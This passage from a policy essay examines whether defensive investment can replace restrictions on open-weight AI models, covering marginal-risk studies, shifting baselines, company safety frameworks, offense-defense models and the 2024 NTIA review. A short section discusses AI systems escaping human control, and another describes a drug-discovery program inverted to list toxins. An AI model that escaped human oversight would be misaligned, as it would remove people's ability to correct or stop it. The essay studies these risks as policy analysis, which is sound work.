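They listed three assumptions behind this conclusion: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved. The second is a prediction that defensive investment will happen, and another is close to what the two camps dispute. Stating the assumptions openly is a merit of the method because later analysts can see what to recheck. But the conclusion is about the models of early 2024 and cannot be applied to the much more capable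 ones of late 2026.

The paper reached the opposite conclusion in its other worked case, fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these in Photoshop, but that took skill. Once someone has fine-tuned an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, non-experts can use it easily. Several incidents had already caused clear harm. The paper rated the marginal risk as considerable and the defenses as weak. It still did not consider it feasible to stop the spread of the general models, because many run on an iPhone or a MacBook. It favored action against models tailored for this purpose and against distribution of the images.

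A high marginal risk does not show that a restriction would work. The paper acknowledges that its method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What the earlier studies were missing

Kapoor and colleagues also scored one earlier study from each of seven misuse categories against the six steps. They found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven.

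| Misuse | Main gaps in the study |
| --- | --- |
| Personalized scam emails | Whether AI-written messages get past the protections in email services and operating systems |
| Cyberattacks using malware | Who the attackers are; comparison with closed models or the internet |
| Disinformation | Whether cheaper text persuades anyone; the cost of distributing it |
| Biological weapons | Comparison with information on the internet; controls on raw materials and benchtop DNA synthesizers |
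| Voice-cloning scams | Direct comparison with closed models or other technologies |
| Fake sexual images | Comparison with closed models or Photoshop; existing legal and technical defenses |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

By the paper's scoring, four of the studies offered no evidence of marginal risk, and only the one on child sexual abuse material fully covered existing defenses. A study of AI-written scams that doesn't examine email filters can't show that the scams will get past them, and advocates of defense can't cite it as evidence that the filters will stop them.

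The one complete study documented added harm. Photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined. But most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and the study warned that a surge in such material would make it harder for moderators and police to find real children who needed help.

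The "six of seven" finding describes the quality of the argument up to 2023, not the level of danger. The paper assessed one study per category and did not require it to compare open-weight models with anything else. Some of the studies were not designed to measure marginal risk.

### Missing evidence and evidence of safety

People often confuse having no evidence of added risk with having evidence that there is none. Evidence may be lacking only because nobody has measured the risk properly, whereas evidence of no added risk means that somebody has measured it and found it negligible.

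For most kinds of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues find existing research insufficient to characterize the marginal risk, though they stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. They draw firmer conclusions in their two worked cases, only one of which favors open-weight models. The paper therefore shows that many confident warnings lacked sufficient evidence, but not that releasing weights is safe.

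*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on AI and biological weapons. Two experiments had compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from one of its models but had not made clear whether the result was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that access to information through the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack.

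A non-significant result alone does not establish that the risk is low. If a model doubled the share of people who succeed at a task, from 20% to 40%, a trial with 22 people in each group would miss the improvement more than half the time. The review acknowledges that the samples were small and that the researchers had not ruled out danger from future models. Its better argument for low risk is that obtaining information is only an early stage of a biological attack.

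Showing that a released model adds no risk would require more demanding experiments. Researchers would have to decide in advance how large an increase in risk they could tolerate, then run a trial big enough to rule out a larger one, using a version of the model without its safeguards. Even then, the result would apply only to that model and to the defenses in place at the time.

Until such evidence exists, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues place it on those who would regulate. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, favor erring on the side of safety when data are limited. Because nobody can recall published weights, caution has the stronger case where the possible harm is catastrophic, but a much weaker one for harms such as scam emails.

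### The choice of baseline

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with a baseline, so it depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same harmful task. Ten would succeed with web search alone, 20 with a closed model and its safeguards, 28 with the best open-weight model already available and 30 with a new open-weight model. The new model's marginal risk is 20 extra successes compared with web search, 10 compared with the closed model and two compared with the existing open-weight model.

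These figures are all correct, but they suit different decisions. The comparison with web search indicates how much extra danger defenders have to deal with. The comparison with a closed model helps a developer choose between publishing weights and selling access. Its result depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. The comparison with existing open-weight models suits a developer acting alone, who cannot withdraw what others have released.

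A government, by contrast, can make a rule for many developers over several years, so it should compare the likely future with the rule to the likely future without it. A figure of two extra successes may be a good reason not to single out one company, but it is little help in deciding whether the rule is worth having.

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already released. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, they found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

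### How small increases add up

A post-AI baseline moves with every release. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and evaluators approve any model that raises it by no more than a tenth. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the first takes it to 1.1% and the second to 1.21%. After 25 releases the chance is almost 11% a year, even though evaluators found only a small increase each time. If they had kept the original 1% as their baseline and rejected any model that took the chance to more than double that, they would have rejected the eighth release.

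The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) warned that a long series of minor increases in risk could lead developers to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without meaning to. Alaga and Chen made the same criticism. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, also made it in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, which calls the problem "risk creep". The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can pass any marginal risk test by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies can each add 1% in the same month.

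One reply is that risks overlap. An attacker needs only one good model, so a second model with the same abilities adds little. A commenter on the blog post illustrated this with AI that escapes human control. They imagined that each developer had an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and that the first such AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Having three developers instead of two raises the chance of disaster only from 86.4% to 89.3%. The post's author accepted that simply adding up the risks is misleading when they overlap. This reply is good when a new model only matches an old one, but not when each release is a little more capable than the last, as in the example of the 25 releases.

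The Frontier Model Forum also reports objections to a fixed baseline. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer holding itself to 2023 standards could fall behind less careful competitors. The concern about competitors is serious for a single company, but a rule that binds all developers would address it better than a baseline that rises with the least careful one.

Measurement is a more practical difficulty. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a generally sensible approach, partly because catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate their absolute probability well. The 1% in the example is far more precise than any real estimate. But evaluators can use a fixed baseline without estimating absolute probability. For each release, they can compare people using the new model with people using only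 the tools of 2023.

Advocates of defensive investment can best reply that defenses improve too. If new defenses cut the risk by about 9% between one release and the next, the total risk in the example would never rise. This condition is demanding because defenses must improve in the same field as the danger and keep pace with the releases. Evaluators could check whether it is met, but only by tracking the total risk, because comparing each model with the previous one will not show whether defense is falling behind.

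### Company policies and release decisions since 2025

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's framework had a similar provision, but the company used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments.

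Meta's test was harder for a model to fail, because a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from the outside. They also argue that relaxing safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They add that no aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

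In 2025, OpenAI made this kind of comparison for its open-weight model gpt-oss and released the weights after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing open and closed models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this baseline shifts as new models come out and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Such releases can also affect assessments of closed models, since Microsoft's framework compares the company's models with the open-weight ones currently available.

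Other industries compare new risks with existing ones without letting risk build up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. Because the principle allows no increase in risk, small increases can't accumulate. American aviation rules also set an absolute limit of one per billion flight hours on failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. AI has no equivalent of either rule, and the paper lists the accumulation of risk across many developers as an unsolved problem.

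Kapoor and colleagues asked in 2024 how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that this remains unclear.

The newest application of marginal risk, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), was written for the safety organization Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. It would match the scrutiny of a release to how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This approach has the usual weakness of a moving baseline. If the best closed models become very dangerous, a model well below them can still be dangerous.

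Tse and colleagues limit that weakness by adding fixed red lines in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and would suspend the release of any model that crossed one. They recommend testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after modifying it, and setting stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also warn that small increases in risk compound, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through a controlled service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

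They also make societal resilience part of the threshold. A release becomes unacceptable when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb, so a model that is unsafe to publish in a poorly defended society might be safe in a better defended one. Investment that improves defenses would therefore permit more capable releases. But published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest hospitals and the least secure networks, so a developer that judged resilience by conditions at home would underestimate the risk elsewhere.

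## When defense can stand in for restriction

If better defenses can make a release acceptable, as Tse and colleagues propose, then at some level of defense the drawbacks of a restriction outweigh its benefits. Nobody has measured that level, but we can work out what it depends on. Preventing a pandemic requires a far higher level of defense than stopping phishing emails.

### The chain from capability to harm

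*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In its example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. The initial harm occurs if an email gets the criminal into a company's files. If the company makes weapons, the impact may come much later, when a foreign state that bought the files copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

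Interventions on development and diffusion change what AI can do or who can get it. Release restrictions belong here, along with safety training. Bernardi and colleagues call everything later in the chain adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread. There are three kinds:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can hide its employees' contact details, and a government can prosecute offenders.
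- Defense makes the attempt fail. The company can train its staff to recognize phishing, or require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage once an attempt has succeeded. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, and a city can rehearse restarting its power grid.

Defensive investment can go into all three. But because the definition takes the spread of AI as given, the framework alone can't show that adaptation makes a restriction unnecessary.

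Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for investing more in defense. First, training costs keep falling, so a government that relied on controlling capabilities would have to supervise ever smaller developers. By one estimate, 29 organizations had already trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Second, safeguards are unreliable. Third, restrictions also block beneficial uses, since a model that knows no virology can't help a bioterrorist or a student trying to combat disease.

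These are all reasons why restriction falls short, but they don't show that adaptation would be enough, so the paper presents adaptation as a complement to restriction. It compares combining the two to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. It advises companies to release their most advanced systems in stages, so that society has time to adapt, and warns that adapting can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely known.

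The boundary between restriction and adaptation is less clear than in the diagram. Synthesis screening counts as avoidance in this scheme because it keeps a necessary resource from the attacker. An earlier paper, which shares an author with this one, classifies screening chemical orders as a restriction on capabilities, because making a toxin requires the ingredients as well as the AI. In the dispute over open weights, whether a measure affects who can download a model matters more than how it is classified.

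### When a restriction is worth its cost

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) addresses when governments should restrict AI capabilities. By default, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene later in the chain from capability to harm, where it is easier to tell misuse from legitimate use. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the model's developer often cannot know which. They would restrict a capability when later measures are not effective enough, when the potential harm is large, and when the restriction can limit misuse without limiting much legitimate use. Their example of weak later measures is nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to keep others from getting them.

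In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell think developers should sometimes offer controlled access to high-risk systems instead of publishing their weights, and that governments might require this where the stakes are high enough.

Anderljung and Hazell discuss a case that shows the limits of restricting access to a model. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that penalized toxic molecules and changed it to reward them. Within hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell still favor controlled access to such programs because fewer people could then cause harm, but they think controls on chemical synthesis probably matter more.

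They also offer a rough calculation that multiplies two ratios. The first is the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use. The second is the share of misuse that the restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate use that it destroys. If the product is above one, the harm that the restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

Defenses reduce the benefit of restricting a model's release. Suppose that an open-weight model would cause 100 units of expected harm a year with neither defenses nor a restriction. Defenses would stop 80% of attacks, and a restriction would deny half of the attackers access. Expected harm would then be 20 units with defenses alone, 50 with the restriction alone and 10 with both. The restriction would therefore prevent 50 units of harm a year without defenses, but only 10 with them.

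Let H be the harm without either measure, d the share of attacks that defenses stop, and r the share of attackers whom the restriction shuts out. The remaining harm is H × (1 − d) × (1 − r), and the restriction prevents H × (1 − d) × r.

Suppose that legitimate use of the model is worth 1,000 a year and that the restriction would destroy 2% of it, which is 20. Without defenses, the two ratios are 0.1 and 25. Their product is 2.5, so the restriction is worth having. With defenses, the first ratio drops to 0.02 and the product to 0.5, so the restriction is no longer worth having, even though it would still halve the remaining harm.

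That result depends on the stakes. With a potential harm of 100, the restriction is no longer worthwhile once defenses block more than 60% of attacks. The threshold rises to 96% if the potential harm is 1,000 and to 99.6% if it is 10,000. Defense can therefore make restriction unnecessary for ordinary fraud but not for pandemics, even if it blocks the same share of attacks in both fields.

The example assumes that defenses work equally well against the attackers the restriction stops and those it doesn't. The restriction saves less than 10 if it mainly stops novices whom defenses would have stopped anyway, and more than 10 if it leaves attackers with weaker models that are easier to defend against.

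It also assumes that halving the number of attackers halves the harm, which is reasonable for fraud but not for catastrophes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers halving the number of people who would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could easily make one. He thinks this might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving helps only if the number of such people needed to devastate civilization lies between the new total and the old one, and nobody knows whether that number is one or many thousands. The same reasoning applies to denying half of them access to a model.

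In the extreme case, a single success is a catastrophe. Suppose 20 people try; these numbers are illustrative too. With no defenses, all 20 succeed, so a restriction that shuts out ten of them achieves nothing. If defenses stop each attempt with a probability of 80%, the chance of catastrophe is about 99% with 20 attackers and 89% with ten. If the probability is 93%, the chance is about 77% with 20 attackers and 52% with ten. Better defenses have made the restriction more valuable, whereas with fraud they made it less valuable. Its value falls again only when defenses are close to perfect. At 99.9%, the restriction reduces the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%.

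### Falling costs and the adaptation buffer

The share of attackers whom a restriction shuts out also changes over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it. They also increase the performance a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the models of a few rich developers and then spread to others.

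Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) builds a policy argument on this pattern. It responds to a proposal by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced models at any given time. Only a handful of developers can afford to train those, so a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage. The cost of reaching it keeps falling, so a government that wants to control it has to watch more and more people.

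She asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, whether or not a better one exists.

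Toner observes that many supporters of open models stop after showing that control would fail, as if that also removed the danger. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power grid and water system operators rework their security, and build the best models' abilities into common defensive software before attackers have them. They could also develop antivirals that work against many viruses and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

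The buffer can be lengthened either by better forecasting, which starts it earlier, or by a limited delay in the capability's spread, which ends it later. Toner supports both. She values the usual lag of months or years before an open equivalent appears, and she says her view is not very different from that of people who want to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. So despite the essay's title, she rejects only restriction without an end date.

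Falling training costs are a good argument against permanent control but a much weaker one against a short delay. In the first months after a capability appears, few developers can train a model that has it, so a rule on publishing weights needs to bind only them. This is when the restriction is least invasive and defenders have the most to gain from extra time. If one of those developers publishes the weights, everyone else can avoid the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues therefore treat the release of weights as a separate, irreversible way for capabilities to spread.

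Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. New techniques might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and the operators of critical infrastructure might be very hard to reform. She is pessimistic about how society would fare if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

### Delay and faster defense

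A timeline, again with illustrative numbers, shows the role of delay. A closed model gains a dangerous capability in month 0, open-weight models gain it in month 6, and defenses against it are ready in month 18. For the 12 months in between, attackers have the capability but the defenses are not ready.

| Policy | Open-weight models have the capability | Defenses ready | Months exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
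| No change | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 |
| Six months of delay | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |
| Defenses six months faster | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 |
| Both | Month 12 | Month 12 | 0 |

A month of delay shortens the exposure as much as finishing the defensive work a month sooner, but in this example neither delay nor faster work is enough alone. Good forecasting can also shorten it. If defenders anticipate the capability and start work six months before it appears, they also finish in month 12. The measured lag on general tests is now closer to three months than six, which would lengthen the exposure.

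Faster defense also often lasts beyond a single threat. A hospital that has learned to install patches in days will do so for the next threat, while a government has to impose a new delay for each new capability. A delay also works only if every capable developer observes it. If a foreign company publishes in month 6 anyway, defenders gain nothing. Defenders also have to use the extra time. If officials respond to a six-month delay by starting six months later, the exposure is still 12 months. Buterin made the same point in his 80,000 Hours interview, saying that people who want to pause AI should explain what they would do with the extra time.

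Toner also worries about several threats at once. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, each takes 18 months to defend against, and the same team must deal with them in turn. Society would be exposed to the first for 12 months, the second for 24 and the third for 36. Delaying each release by six months would shorten each exposure by six months, but the backlog would keep growing. Only more defensive capacity or a slower arrival of new capabilities would stop that growth.

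For some capabilities, an adequate defense may never be ready. In that case, delaying a model's release postpones the exposure without shortening it. The delay may still be worth something, since people are safe in the meantime, but it no longer serves as time to prepare a defense.

### Conditions for full substitution

For defense to replace restriction completely, four things have to be true:

1. **Effective defenses exist.** It must be possible to stop a large enough share of attacks at a price that someone will pay.
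2. **They arrive in time.** If open-weight models get the capability first, a restriction would still be useful until the defenses are ready.
3. **They cover the weakest targets.** An average can hide large gaps. Suppose that 80 of 100 hospitals have perfect protection and 20 have none. An attacker who picks a hospital at random fails 80% of the time, but one who looks for an unprotected hospital first always succeeds.
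4. **The remaining harm is tolerable.** Society must be able to bear it, and a restriction that reduced it further must cost more than it would save.

The strong form of the argument for defense requires all four conditions to hold for every dangerous capability AI ever reaches. Someone deciding whether to restrict a particular model can check them only for that model's capabilities.

### Software

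The theoretical case for substituting defense for restriction is strongest in cybersecurity. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They modeled the search for zero days, which are software flaws known to an attacker but not to the people who could fix them. If a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds D at random, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D) / N zero days.

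When an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding software flaws, more investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If there are ten flaws, the attacker has on average 0.9 zero days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and none when each finds all ten. Two sides that search only a little are unlikely to find the same flaws, but the number of flaws is finite, so the defender eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defender leaves gaps in the line until it has enough troops to fill them.

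AI that finds flaws with little effort acts like an increase in effort by both attackers and defenders. In this model, giving it to everyone would be harmful at first and helpful later. Garfinkel and Dafoe judge the short-term effect ambiguous, partly because both sides' automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender. They think defense would have a decisive advantage if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

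After a defender finds a flaw, a developer has to write a patch and every user has to install it. The simple model omits these steps and treats the flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes much of the attacker's advantage to defenders' greater need for coordination. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the favorable long-run result matters only if companies invest. The big technology companies probably will, but organizations that lag behind may not, and if they do nothing while attackers invest, the attackers gain.

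*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a newer model, casts some doubt on the long run as well. It compares how much an extra unit of AI achieves for each side. When neither side has invested, the attacker's AI can only strengthen attacks. Once defenders rely on AI, the attacker's AI can also wear down that protection, and it has more to wear down as defenders invest more. A defender's initial advantage can therefore shrink. Extra defense still reduces risk in this model, but each unit achieves less relative to the attacker's. The two results are compatible, because defenders can eventually fix a finite stock of flaws but may have to keep renewing an AI system that watches for intruders. If both hold, permanently repairing software is a safer investment than AI monitoring.

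The defender's speed also matters. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defenses before any of them raises the alarm. In its model, a small loss in the defender's relative speed raises the chance of a breach as much as an exponential increase in the number of attacks would. For example, if ten layers of defense each catch half of the attackers who reach them, about one attack in 1,000 gets through. If slower responses cut that to 40% per layer, about six in 1,000 do. Defenders can compensate by adding layers, and they have the advantage that they can deliberately slow attacks down, for example by locking accounts or requiring human approval for risky actions.

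On theory alone, software can plausibly meet the first condition and, for well-run organizations, perhaps the second. The weakest targets are the main obstacle. For most cyberattacks, the remaining harm would be tolerable because a robbed company can usually recover, but defenses against an attack that could shut down a power grid for weeks would have to meet the much higher standard that applies to catastrophes.

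*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether there is a single offense-defense balance, because the term can refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how much effort they take. It argues that the goal is to shift things further toward defense, whichever side is ahead. This is sensible advice for deciding where to spend money, but it doesn't establish that defense makes restriction unnecessary, because defenses may improve and still fall short of the level required.

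### Biology and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Biology looks worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Pilz and colleagues expect that developers with the best models could often use them to protect everyone against weaker ones, but they name biotechnology as a field where even superior models might not be enough.

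The mechanism that eventually favors defenders in software is also hard to find in biology. It depends on a limited number of weak points and on the defender winning at any weak point both sides reach. The number of possible pathogens is practically unlimited, and identifying one does not stop it the way a patch stops an exploit. Defenders can partly get around this by targeting how diseases spread. Filters and masks act on every airborne virus someone could design, because all of them have to travel through the air.

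With such measures, biology plausibly meets the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because fitting buildings with filters takes years and the buffer may last only months. Coverage is also a problem, since an attacker needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen, and an outbreak can begin wherever protection is poorest. Stopping 80% or even 96% of attempts to start a pandemic may still leave far too much remaining harm.

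Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is an extreme version of this concern. It holds that if technology continues to advance, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely under anything like the present world order. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. His example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a few people would want to destroy a city, but deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die.

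Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can end once protection becomes affordable, so it can be worth delaying a dangerous technology until the protective one arrives. If no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, the strong form of the argument for defense fails. That argument would also fail if AI made one of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" attainable.

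Even then, a release restriction would not be sufficient. In Bostrom's example, other scientists soon rediscover the secret, and he regards censorship as at best a stopgap. His general solution is policing that could intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, which would take surveillance on a scale most people would find appalling. For biology he also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. This would directly address the problem of the weakest supplier.

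Kapoor and Narayanan give the best reply in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability for AI catastrophes, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. In their view, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Like the industry letter, they also warn that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, citing the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

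This objection is strong against permanent surveillance justified by a hypothesis. It is weaker against delaying a model's release by a few months after it fails a test, because the test is evidence about that model and the burden is much smaller. Kapoor and Narayanan also want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions prove wrong. Funding better disease detection easily meets that standard, but publishing the weights of a model that might help people make pandemic viruses meets it only if the defenses are already in place.

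### Loss of control over AI

Everything so far concerns people who misuse AI. Toner states that her argument does not cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people.

The adaptation buffer begins when a capability appears in a closed model that its developer controls, and it ends when attackers get an equivalent. If the danger is that the closed model itself gets out of control, there may be no buffer. Restricting open weights would not prevent that either, although it could limit how many people later run a similar system without supervision.

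Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual version of the problem, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. As illustrations, they suggest that regulators could limit automation in high-stakes fields, require human approval for certain decisions, and remove AI systems that made harmful ones. They make no claim about how well these measures would work. The measures would be useful only while people could still enforce them.

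Kapoor and Narayanan are more confident. They consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, in the sense that the true risk may be zero, and they expect hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity to protect against a misbehaving AI as well as a human attacker. But they acknowledge that open releases, which they favor as a source of resilience, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would be difficult if a dangerous model's weights were already public.

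## The 2024 NTIA review and what governments did afterwards

In 2024 the US government reviewed the case for restricting open-weight models and decided not to restrict them for the time being. NTIA, the agency that carried out the review, said it did not have enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. The decision is commonly read as Washington officially choosing defense over restriction, but NTIA's stated reason was narrower.

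### The assignment

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, and then to advise the president on their risks and benefits and how to regulate them. NTIA, which did this work for the department, published a request for comment in February 2024, received 332 responses, and held two public events with policy and technology experts. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on July 30, 2024.

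The order covered only "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with tens of billions of parameters and broad training data that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control. A model that met this definition was covered even if it had safeguards.

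NTIA recognized that the order's size requirement would become outdated. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, already beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules had only hundreds of millions of parameters. The order's definition also excluded the smaller image generators that people used to make fake sexual images, which were some of the best-documented harm from open weights. NTIA advised officials to consider tested capabilities, training data and number of users as well as size.

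### How NTIA weighed risks and benefits

Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA looked for marginal risk, but it required a risk to meet all three of its conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from models people could already download. Benefits had to meet the same conditions.

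The last condition reflects that a rule can affect only models that are still unpublished. It also means that the baseline shifts as new models are released, so small increases in risk could add up. NTIA recognized that a risk could fail its test and still be serious. It wrote that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, and that the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

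On biological and chemical weapons, NTIA concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave users more help than they could get from the internet. It said this could change if models were trained on confidential or specially selected weapons data, or if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. Models have since become far better at multi-step reasoning, so the 2024 finding is weak evidence about current ones. NTIA's other argument, that information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, remains more convincing.

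NTIA was less sure about cyberattacks. It thought phishing and similar tricks might be the largest near-term risk, but noted that attackers already had free tools and might not switch to open-weight models. Open weights also help defenders, who can adapt a model to their own network, run it on confidential data, and imitate attackers realistically. NTIA noted, however, that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

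The international part of NTIA's analysis is now the most outdated. In 2024, NTIA said that many American open-weight models were better than most closed models from other countries. It therefore worried that China would build on American weights and get around the controls on chip exports. It also hoped that other countries would adopt American models and depend less on Chinese ones.

NTIA did not reach an overall verdict because it thought models were changing too quickly for anyone to say whether the marginal risks of open weights exceeded the marginal benefits.

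### Three options

NTIA considered three policies.

| Option | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the weights of some or all dual-use models | Could keep specialized biological models from attackers and advanced models from rival states | Hinders safety research and outside scrutiny; may push talent abroad; misses small models; does little if other countries publish |
| Monitor, and build the capacity to respond | Gives the government time to hire experts; allows measures aimed at specific risks; keeps most benefits of openness | Costs public money; burdens small companies; may expose trade secrets; could achieve little if done badly |
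| Accept or promote openness | Imposes the least regulation; helps small businesses and academic researchers | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce new risks; may give dangerous models to anyone from amateurs to foreign states |

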